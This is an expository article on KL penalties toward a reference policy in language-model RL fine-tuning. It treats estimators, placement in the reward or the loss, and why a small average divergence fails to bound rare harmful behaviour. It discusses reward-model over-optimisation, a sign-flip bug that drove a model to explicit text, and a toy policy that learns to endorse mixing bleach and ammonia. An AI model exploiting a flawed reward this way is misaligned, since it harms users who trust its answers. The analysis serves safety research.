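# KL penalties toward a reference policy, and the worst-case divergence they are meant to bound

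## Policies, states and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a score for the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When developers fine-tune an existing model this way, they often subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a fixed reference model, usually the same model before fine-tuning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951 to measure the difference between two probability distributions.

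The penalty helps keep a language model's text coherent. Many researchers also hope it will make the model safer, since a model that stays close to a familiar one should not do anything drastic that the familiar one would never do. But the penalty is an average over the situations that come up in training, and these researchers want the model to be safe in every situation, including rare ones and ones that never come up in training.

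### Policies, states and trajectories

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a chat model, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the state is the user's prompt plus the tokens produced so far. If a user types "Can I mix bleach and ammonia?", that question is the initial state, s₀. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one, say "No", and the next state, s₁, is the question followed by "No". This repeats until the model produces an end marker. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and one complete run is an episode. A reward is a number that rates an action or, as is usual for chat models, the finished answer.

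The probability of a trajectory τ is a product:

p_π(τ) = ρ₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here ρ₀ is the frequency of each starting prompt and p describes how the environment responds. Within a single answer, p just adds the latest token to the state. In a longer conversation, or when the model uses tools, the state also includes the user's replies and the tools' outputs, which the policy does not choose. Lambert's *Training Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback, describes a common simplification that treats the prompt as the only state and the whole answer as one action.

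The state distribution records how often each state occurs when a given policy acts on given prompts. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, explain it by a thought experiment: run the policy for infinitely many trajectories and count how often each state turns up. Theoretical work often gives later steps less weight through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, accordingly write

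ρ_π(s) = P(s₀ = s) + γ·P(s₁ = s) + γ²·P(s₂ = s) + …

For chat models, γ is usually 1. The distribution over states changes when the prompts change, and also when the policy changes, because the state includes the tokens the model has already generated. For example, a model that always opens with "No" never reaches a state where its answer begins with "Yes".

### Where the penalty comes from

Most language-model developers know the penalty from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, describes the standard pipeline. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict such answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers, and the researchers used rankings on 33,000 prompts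 to train a reward model. This network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, fitted so that the difference between two answers' numbers gives the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. In the last step, the supervised model generated answers to 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored them, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers also applied a KL penalty at every token for departing from the original supervised model, which served as the reference policy, π_ref.

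They did so to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. The model's score is a noisy proxy for human judgement, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A policy optimised strongly for this score can produce answers that the reward model overrates.

The penalty was used before this pipeline existed. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next note in melodies and kept a frozen copy of it. They then used reinforcement learning to push a second copy towards rules of music theory, and penalised its divergence from the frozen one. The idea came from KL control, a branch of optimal control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior policy. They distrusted the reward because rules of music theory capture only part of what makes a melody good, so the network had to keep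 what it had learned from data. The same method also raised the share of valid strings when the network generated text encodings of drug-like molecules.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty when fine-tuning large pretrained language models on human judgements. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, fitted a reward model to the choices, and trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the reward minus β·log(π/π_ref), where β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty kept the outputs varied and the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. On the style tasks, people judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and relevant. Without it, one continuation began "! These These These sound flowed instantly".

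An accident in that project shows that a model can write fluently and still behave badly. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training produced a model that still wrote natural language but was optimized for negative ratings. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

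Lambert reports in *Regularization* that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty to a reference model. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes a move away from the penalty for agents that work through long tasks with tools, with the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leaving it out. Many recipes for such agents take their reward from a program that checks the result, which Lambert considers much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model.

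### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same actions,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) · log [P(a) / Q(a)]

KL(P‖Q) is the average of log P minus log Q over actions drawn from P. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never negative, is zero only when P and Q are identical, and has no upper limit. Swapping P and Q can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

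Take the question about bleach and ammonia, whose mixture gives off toxic gas, and suppose that only two first tokens are possible, "No" and "Yes". The reference policy gives "Yes" a probability of one in a thousand. After fine-tuning on a flawed reward, the new policy gives it one in two. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.999) ≈ 3.107 − 0.346 = 2.761 nats

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.001·ln(0.001/0.5) + 0.999·ln(0.999/0.5) ≈ −0.006 + 0.691 = 0.685 nats

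Other probabilities bring out the difference between the two directions:

| "Yes" under π | "Yes" under π_ref | KL(π‖π_ref), nats | KL(π_ref‖π), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

As "Yes" becomes rarer under the reference, KL(π‖π_ref) grows without limit while KL(π_ref‖π) barely changes. The bottom row shows the opposite case, in which the new policy almost never does something the reference does half the time, and KL(π‖π_ref) is modest. The KL penalty uses KL(π‖π_ref), often called the reverse KL, so it is large where π regularly does what π_ref almost never does, and fairly small where π only narrows the reference's range of behaviour.

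That asymmetry is why Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call this direction "safety-conscious". Bad outcomes that are very unlikely under the reference have to stay very unlikely under any policy with a small divergence from it. Their probability can still rise by a large factor, though, because the formula weights each action by its probability under π, so an action that π takes only occasionally adds little. If "Yes" rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, KL(π‖π_ref) is only about 0.006 nats.

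Imitation training uses the KL divergence in the other direction. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a policy to a record of what an expert did. Ghasemipour and colleagues write its objective as KL(π_expert‖π), averaged over the states that the expert visits. This equals the average of −log π(a|s) over the expert's recorded actions, plus a constant independent of π. Minimising it therefore makes the expert's actions as probable as possible, which is ordinary maximum-likelihood training. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a recent robotics paper, states the objective in the same way. The supervised stage of RLHF is also imitation training, with the contractors' answers as the record.

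This objective can make KL(π_expert‖π) small while leaving KL(π‖π_expert) unbounded. Suppose the expert always answers "No" and the imitator answers "Yes" once in a hundred times. KL(π_expert‖π) is then ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, which is a very good fit by the standards of imitation training, but KL(π‖π_expert) is infinite. So when the reference policy is itself an imitation of a trusted person, its training makes only the first of these divergences small, and the KL penalty then measures distance from the imitation rather than from the person.

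### Average and worst-case divergence

The KL divergence between two policies' distributions over whole answers equals the expected sum of the per-token divergences along answers drawn from π, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. In the experiments on positive-sounding text, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to reach a divergence of 10 nats over continuations of 24 tokens, an average of about 0.4 nats per token.

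Across many states there are two ways to condense the per-state divergences into one number. The average divergence takes their mean under some state distribution ρ:

D_avg(π, π_ref) = E_{s∼ρ} [ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)) ]

The worst-case divergence takes the largest of them over a stated set of states S:

D_max(π, π_ref) = max_{s∈S} KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

In RLHF, ρ is the distribution of states that π produces on the training prompts, and the penalty is a sample estimate of the average divergence. A designer who fears a rare disaster cares about the worst-case divergence, because one irreversible act in one state can cause the disaster, and a rare state contributes little to the average. If the bleach question made up one state in 10,000 and the two policies agreed everywhere else, the average divergence would be about 0.0003 nats and the worst-case divergence 2.76 nats.

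People nonetheless compute the average, for practical reasons. Schulman and colleagues used both the average and the maximum over states to compare a policy before and after a training update, with the old policy as the first argument. Their theorem guaranteeing that an update does not make performance worse requires the maximum, but their algorithm uses the average because a separate constraint for every state is "impractical to solve". Eleven years later, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same substitution for language models, replacing the maximum over prompts in its bound with the mean over a batch during training.

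Text has too many possible states to check the worst-case divergence directly. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows roughly 10¹¹³ different 24-token continuations of each opening passage, and the training runs of Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million. Most of those continuations are gibberish that no user will ever see, so a worst-case divergence means little until someone specifies which states S contains. Cohen and colleagues choose a set that suits an agent acting in the world. Their constraint averages over the actions the policy would take, but takes the maximum over everything it might observe. For a chat model with tools, that maximum covers every possible sequence of user messages and tool outputs, however improbable.

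## How the KL penalty works in fine-tuning

A training run with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_{x∼D} [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} [r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

Here x is a prompt from the training set D, y is a complete answer and r(x, y) is its reward. Each nat of divergence lowers J by β points of reward. At β = 0.1, a change in behaviour that adds 5 nats increases J only if it raises the average reward by more than half a point. J does not depend on what the policy does on prompts outside D.

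### From whole answers to single tokens

Because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum. If sₜ is the state before token t, then

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σₜ log [π(yₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ)]

Now average both sides over answers drawn from π. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over answers. On the right, averaging over the next token in a fixed state gives the KL divergence in that state, which leaves an average over states:

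KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) = Σₜ E_{sₜ∼π} [ KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ)) ]

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. It also holds for an agent that uses tools. The probability of a trajectory then includes factors for the environment's responses, but these are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio.

The states on the right come from π, the policy in training, not from π_ref. Suppose answers to the bleach question have two tokens, and the policies differ by 4 nats at the second token after "Yes" but agree after "No". The second token adds 2 nats to the total if π opens with "Yes" half the time, but only 0.004 nats if π opens with "Yes" once in a thousand times, as the reference does. Training can therefore reduce the penalty either by bringing π closer to the reference in some state or by steering π away from states where the two differ.

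In RLHF with PPO, each token carries its own deduction, and the reward model's score arrives only at the last one.

### The policy that maximises the objective

For a given prompt, the best policy has a simple form. Multiply each answer's probability under the reference by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

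To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z. Put this expression in place of r in the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, gives the same identity for whole trajectories. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference".

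Suppose that the reference gives three possible answers to the bleach question, and that a flawed reward model scores the dangerous one highest:

| Answer | Probability under π_ref | Reward | Under π*, β = 1 | Under π*, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | 0.700 | 1 | 0.457 | 0.004 |
| "No, that makes toxic gas." | 0.299 | 2 | 0.530 | 0.091 |
| "Yes, go ahead." | 0.001 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.905 |

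At β = 1 the three products are 0.7·e ≈ 1.903, 0.299·e² ≈ 2.209 and 0.001·e⁴ ≈ 0.055. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 4.167, gives the fourth column. This policy is 0.14 nats from the reference, and it mostly shifts probability from the curt refusal to the explained one. At β = 0.25 the policy is 6.04 nats from the reference and recommends the mixture nine times in ten.

The optimal policy π* can change abruptly with β because the reward, divided by β, is in an exponent. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.25. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward, though language models seldom assign any token sequence a probability of exactly zero. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on π* as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without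 the scale of the rewards.

With the same β, divergence varies from prompt to prompt. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, exp(r/β) cancels and π* equals π_ref. The divergence is concentrated on prompts where the reference gives some probability to answers that score much higher than its usual ones.

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood, Z(x) as the normalising constant and π* as the posterior. *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues for this reading. Training is then variational inference, which adjusts a tractable distribution until it is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to a posterior that is hard to sample from directly. On this view, the penalty is part of what defines a sensible target. Without it, the optimum puts all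 its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however odd, and the variety of the original model disappears. The Bayesian reading also separates choosing a posterior from approximating it. In the table, the prior is good, the evidence is bad, and β determines how much weight the evidence gets. A perfect training algorithm would reproduce the last column exactly.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same optimum to avoid training a separate reward model. It writes the reward as β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels that term, so the method can fit the policy directly to people's choices between pairs of answers.

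### Choosing β

Ziegler and colleagues used a feedback controller to steer β towards their target divergence as training went on. Lambert gives the rule:

eₜ = clip( (KL(πₜ, π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ · (1 + 0.1·eₜ)

The error eₜ is the gap between the measured and target divergence, as a fraction of the target. The clip keeps it between −0.2 and 0.2, and the gain of 0.1 then limits each change in β to 2%. If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15, the error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. If the divergence stayed that high, β would double in 35 updates. When the divergence falls below the target, β shrinks, so the policy can move further. Runs with different random seeds end up at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

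Developers who still use a penalty have since gone back to a small fixed β. TRL, a widely used training library, no longer includes its adaptive controller, and open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's library, uses a fixed β of 0.05. With a fixed β, the final divergence depends on the rewards, whereas the controller adjusts β to keep the divergence near a chosen level. Neither method limits the divergence at any single state.

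If the rewards span a range R, no answer can be more than exp(R/β) times as likely under the optimal policy π* as under the reference. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and β = 0.05, that factor is e²⁰, about 485 million. A type of answer that earns the reward and appears once in a million samples from the reference would appear in 99.8% of samples from π*. This shift produces a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats and so a penalty of 0.69, but it raises the expected reward by almost 1. Real training runs stop far short of this optimum, partly because training can't reinforce a rare answer that the policy never samples, but a small β by itself does very little to hold them back.

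### Estimating the divergence from samples

There are far too many possible answers to add up the KL divergence exactly, so training software estimates it from the answers that the policy generates anyway. It runs both models over each answer and compares the probabilities they gave to the tokens that came up. Let w = π_ref(yₜ|sₜ)/π(yₜ|sₜ) for a sampled token. Two estimators are common:

k1 = −log w

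k3 = w − 1 − log w

The first estimator is the log ratio from the definition of KL divergence. The second, k3, which John Schulman proposed in a 2020 note, adds w − 1, where w = π_ref/π. Under π, the average of w is the sum of π·(π_ref/π) over all tokens, which is 1, so the added term averages to zero and both estimators have the right mean. The added term also offsets some of the noise in the logarithm, and k3 is never negative.

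In the earlier two-token example, where "Yes" has a probability of 0.5 under π and 0.001 under the reference, k1 is 6.21 when the policy draws "Yes" and −0.69 when it draws "No". k3 is 5.22 and 0.31. Both estimators average 2.76 nats, but the k3 values are closer together. However, *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that k3 can have infinite variance when the tails of the two distributions differ enough. If the two probabilities of "Yes" are swapped, a single sample of k3 has a standard deviation of about 16 nats, against 0.2 for k1.

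An accurate estimate of the divergence is useful for a progress chart. To change the policy, however, the algorithm needs the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. The average of an estimator k depends on the parameters in two ways, and the product rule gives a term for each:

∇E_{y∼π}[k] = E_{y∼π}[∇k] + E_{y∼π}[k·∇log π(y|x)]

The gradient of the KL estimator's expected value has two terms. The first comes from the change in the estimator's value on a given answer, and the second from the change in how often the policy produces each answer. Programmers who add the estimator to the loss, the function that the software differentiates, get only the first term, because the software treats the sampled answers as fixed. Those who subtract it from the reward as a plain number get only the second. An estimator with exactly the right average can therefore push the policy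 in the wrong direction.

For k1, the first term is the average of ∇log π, which is zero because it equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The second term is therefore the whole gradient, so putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. Putting k1 in the loss only adds noise and, on average, doesn't pull the policy towards the reference, whatever the value of β. The divergence plotted during training is still accurate.

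With k3 in the loss, the average gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π) at the states the policy visits, whereas the objective uses KL(π‖π_ref). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, puts k3 in the loss. Liu and colleagues compare the numbers that multiply ∇log π: log(π/π_ref) for k1 in the reward and 1 − π_ref/π for k3 in the loss. If π says "Yes" half the time and the reference does so once in a thousand, these are 6.2 and 0.998. If the reference does so once in a million, the first rises to 13.1 and the second stays just under 1. So k3 in the loss hardly distinguishes between something the reference does rarely and something it practically never does. The objective as written does distinguish between them, which is why Cohen and colleagues called the direction KL(π‖π_ref) "safety-conscious".

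The last combination, k3 in the reward, is worse. Because k3 is positive whenever the two probabilities differ, it also lowers the reward for a token that π has made too rare, which tends to make that token rarer still. On average, the gradient is the correct one minus the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), so part of the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference.

Liu and colleagues recommend a third estimator, k2 = ½(log w)². It is a biased estimate of the divergence, but using it in the loss gives the same gradient as using k1 in the reward, provided a whole answer counts as one action and the samples come from the current policy.

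### What the four placements do in practice

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training language models with each combination of estimator and placement. They first checked the theory on a small model of binary sequences, for which they could compute the exact gradient, and found that only k1 in the reward matched that gradient. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. A program compared each final answer to the known solution. They used the model before fine-tuning as the reference and tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

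| Placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero | unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | correct gradient minus that of KL(π_ref‖π) | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | that of KL(π_ref‖π) at visited states | stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at three of the four values of β. Qwen was more robust, and at β = 0.05 it performed about as well as it did without a penalty, as expected if the penalty's average gradient is zero. Using k3 in the reward caused failures in both models.

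Shah and colleagues tested models trained with the two stable placements on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not used in training. At β = 0.05, Qwen with k1 in the reward scored on average 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics than Qwen with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on the science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Putting k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, produced higher scores in every comparison, but Qwen gained more on the unfamiliar science questions and Llama gained more on the familiar mathematics.

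A further run on Qwen supports the gradient explanation. Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the product rule, so even k3 gives the correct gradient. At β = 0.1, every setup with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss alone, and k3 in both places did best on the science questions. Shah and colleagues could not explain why the correct gradient leads to better scores. The models with k3 in the loss alone stayed closer to the reference on both mathematics and biology questions, as measured by KL(π_ref‖π), but still scored lower.

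Larger values of β lowered scores for both stable placements, and in a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, Qwen3-4B did best with no penalty. The results above therefore don't show that the penalty itself raised scores. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from answers that a slightly older version of it produced. Developers train this way to keep their hardware busy. All four placements have biased gradients in this setting, but on an arithmetic game and on the mathematics problems, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each kept training stable, while runs without a penalty were unstable.

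These results show that two programs with the same β and the same documented formula can pull the policy towards the reference with quite different strengths, or not at all. The results measure only accuracy on questions with checkable answers, so they don't show whether any placement of the penalty prevents a rare harmful act.

### Recipes that leave the penalty out

Developers have practical reasons to drop the penalty when they train reasoning models and agents, in addition to Lambert's point that program-checked rewards are harder to over-optimise. Keeping a second model in memory to score every token takes a lot of memory and compute, and the penalty discourages exploration that might find a new way to solve a problem.

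Z.ai's developers removed the KL term from the reasoning stage of their GLM-5 model "to accelerate RL improvement", according to *GLM-5* (2026). The β in their formula is a cutoff rather than a KL coefficient. With β set to 2, the formula discards tokens whose probabilities under the training software and the text-generating software differ by more than a factor of two.

Each stage of reinforcement learning can erode skills learned in the previous one, so GLM-5's training ends with a distillation stage to recover them. The model answers prompts from earlier stages, and each token earns log(π_teacher/π) instead of the usual signal from the reward, where the teacher is a checkpoint saved at the end of an earlier stage. This is k1 with its sign reversed and the teacher as the reference, used without a task reward.

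In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) also set β to zero when training open models as terminal agents on about 13,500 synthetic tasks. Their 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 29.6%. Training was unstable, and runs often collapsed after 300 steps. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the team left it out. They instead used larger groups of attempts per task, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer and more reliable sandboxes. Lambert adds that instability grew when the agent took more than ten turns and was absent below five, and attributes it more to drift from the policy that generated the data than to drift from the original model. *Terminal-RSI*, published in October 2026, also trains without a KL penalty.

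How far program-checked rewards can be trusted depends on the checks. Ivison and colleagues had a language model review all 14,601 of their tasks before repairing them, and it flagged 76% as having tests too weak to ensure that a solution was correct.

Moonshot AI's Kimi models are harder to classify. Lambert describes the recipes from K2 to K3 as having no KL penalty and no reference policy. That is right about a fixed reference, but the loss in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) still contains a log ratio. For each problem the developers sample several answers from the current policy, π_old, and minimise the average of

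( r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ·log [π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)] )²

where r̄ is the mean reward of the sampled answers and τ is a positive constant. This restrains each update relative to the policy that produced the data. K2's training also covered creative writing and open-ended questions, for which the model itself judged the answers, so the developers did without a fixed reference even where no program could check the result. To limit forgetting, they added a loss on a set of hand-picked, high-quality examples.

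Limiting the size of each update does not limit the total distance from the starting model. A bound on Kimi's loss in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) implies that the policy minimising the loss is close to π_old·exp(r/τ), normalised, when τ is large compared with the range of rewards. The next round starts from that policy and multiplies by exp(r/τ) again. After n rounds the result is close to the original model tilted by exp(n·r/τ), as if β had been τ/n. If the policy in the bleach example reached the optimum in each round, forty rounds at τ = 10 would take it from the reference to the last column of the table, where it outputs "Yes" nine times in ten.

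## What a small average divergence does and does not bound

The KL divergence logged at the end of a training run measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, averaged over the training prompts and answers. A small average limits how often the policy does things that the reference policy rarely does, as long as the prompts stay the same, but it doesn't limit the divergence in any one state.

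### Events that are rare under the reference policy

Let E be any set of answers, for example all those that recommend mixing bleach and ammonia. The new policy gives an answer in E with probability p, and the reference policy does so with probability q. Sorting the answers into those in E and the rest splits the divergence into three parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = kl(p‖q) + p·KL(inside E) + (1 − p)·KL(outside E)

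where kl(p‖q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The term kl(p‖q) is the divergence between two distributions with only two outcomes. The other two terms compare the policies' relative probabilities inside E and outside it. They are also KL divergences, so they can't be negative, and dropping them leaves kl(p‖q) ≤ K, where K is the divergence over whole answers. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that discarding detail about a sample never increases the KL divergence. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training for mathematical reasoning, uses the inequality as a lower bound on K. In that paper, E is the set of correct solutions, and kl(p‖q) is the least divergence a policy needs to solve a problem with probability p.

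For an event that the reference policy produces once in a million answers, solving kl(p‖q) = K gives the largest probability that each divergence allows:

| K, nats | Largest p | Cases per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 12,000 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 95,000 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 760,000 |
| 13.8 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

If K is 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for 24-token continuations, a one-in-a-million event can become the usual outcome. K would have to be below about 0.000014 nats to guarantee that the event becomes at most ten times as likely.

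A policy can reach these limits, but it has to raise the total probability of E without changing the relative probabilities of answers within E or outside it, so that the two dropped terms are zero. The optimal policy does this when the reward adds a fixed bonus for answers in E and is otherwise the same for all answers, because exp(r/β) then multiplies the probability of every answer in E by the same factor. If the reward has a flaw like this, the whole divergence can come from making one kind of bad answer more likely.

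K here is the total over a whole episode, so even a small average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over an episode of 10,000 tokens. For an agent that runs without resets, Cohen and colleagues sum over its whole lifetime.

The same inequality holds across many prompts if K is the average divergence over the prompts and p and q are the event's frequencies over them. A small K also limits the change in average performance. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean of any score between 0 and 1 differs between the two policies by at most √(K/2), which is about 0.03 when K is 0.002. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on asynchronous training, uses only an average divergence to give a lower bound on the expected reward after an update. For long answers, this bound is more useful than a companion bound that uses the maximum divergence and has an error term that grows with the square of the answer's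 length.

### The average and the tail of the log ratio

KL(π‖π_ref) is the mean log ratio of π to π_ref over answers drawn from π, so it can be small even when some answers have very large log ratios. It does limit how often such answers are drawn. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that if the divergence is K, the chance that an answer drawn from π is at least N times as likely under π as under π_ref is at most K/(ln N − 1), for N above e.

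The estimator k3 gives a short proof that a small average divergence limits how many answers can become much more likely. For a whole answer, let w = π_ref/π, so that k3 = w − 1 − ln w. This is never negative, and its mean under π is the KL divergence K. If an answer is at least N times as likely under π as under π_ref, then w is at most 1/N and k3 is more than ln N − 1. If a share s of the answers sampled from π are like this, the mean of k3 is at least s·(ln N − 1), so s can't exceed K/(ln N − 1). At K = 1, up to about 8% of answers sampled from π can be at least a million times as likely as under the reference policy.

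Chen and colleagues study how closely a pretrained model fits its data, so they measure the divergence from the data distribution to the model, but the inequality holds for any pair of distributions. On a graph-reasoning task, they found that the KL divergence fell steadily through training while the share of answers with large ratios sometimes grew. A checkpoint can therefore have a lower KL divergence than another but a larger share of answers with large ratios.

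The ratio for a single answer can be very large. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, calculate that an answer with probability p under π can be exp(K/p) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With K = 0.1 and p = 0.01, that is about 22,000. Their performance guarantees for RLHF rely on a separate assumption that these ratios stay moderate for every policy near the reference. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a similar assumption and notes that the constraint on KL(π‖π_ref) does not itself guarantee it.

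### The bound at every prompt

A much stronger result holds for π*, the exact optimum of the penalised objective. At each prompt, π* scores at least as well as any other policy, including the reference policy, which pays no penalty. So

E_{π*}[r] − β·KL(π*‖π_ref) ≥ E_{π_ref}[r]

and rearranging gives, for rewards that span a range R,

KL(π*(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)) ≤ (E_{π*}[r] − E_{π_ref}[r]) / β ≤ R/β

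*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument as a step in a longer proof. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the divergence is at most 20 nats at every prompt.

This is the worst-case bound that the penalty is meant to provide. It applies to any reward in the range, however flawed, and to rare prompts as much as common ones. A prompt's frequency multiplies both its reward and its penalty, so it cancels when the policy can choose its behaviour at each prompt separately. The argument also holds from any partial answer, since the policy could always continue as the reference policy would and incur no further penalty.

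A divergence limit of 20 nats is loose, more than enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain. For rarer events, the earlier limit of exp(R/β) on probability ratios, which Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also derive in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, is much tighter. At β = 0.05, it limits an event with a reference probability of one in a trillion to about one in 2,000, while the 20-nat limit alone would allow a probability of 0.74. At β = 1, the divergence is at most 1 nat and no answer becomes more than 2.7 times as likely, which would be a strong safety guarantee if a trained model satisfied it at every prompt.

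### Why a trained network need not satisfy it

The proof assumes that the policy's behaviour can be set separately at each prompt. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that raises the reward on a mathematics problem also somewhat changes the network's answers to medical questions. The penalty discourages this change only if the training set includes medical questions, because otherwise the objective does not depend on the network's answers to them.

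In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) rearranges the formula for π* into an equation for the log ratio and fits it to data by least squares. A perfect fit guarantees the optimal policy everywhere if the data give positive weight to every pair of a context and an outcome, and if the network can represent that policy. No set of prompts for a chat model comes close to meeting the first condition.

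Song and colleagues make a related objection to the claim that direct preference optimisation is equivalent to RLHF. The equivalence needs the log ratio to match the reward for every prompt and every answer, which they call unrealistic. Supervised learning normally gives accuracy only on average over the data.

They show how much this matters with an example that has three possible answers, only two of which the reference policy ever gives. Suppose the optimal policy puts all its probability on those two, and the learned policy's implied reward for each is too low by a small amount e. Each of the two probabilities is then exp(−e/β) times its optimal value, and the remaining probability goes to the third answer. With e = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the third answer gets 18%. The learned policy fits the data very well, but KL(π‖π_ref) is infinite because the reference policy never gives that answer.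 With a real language model as the reference, the divergence would be large but finite.

RLHF with a bounded reward avoids this failure because it measures the penalty on answers that the policy itself generates. Song and colleagues tested the difference by adding such a penalty to direct preference optimisation and training models to summarise Reddit posts. The divergence from the reference policy fell from 44.9 to 27.1 nats for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 69.0 to 49.0 nats for one with 2.8 billion. However, the generated answers provide information only about prompts in the training set.

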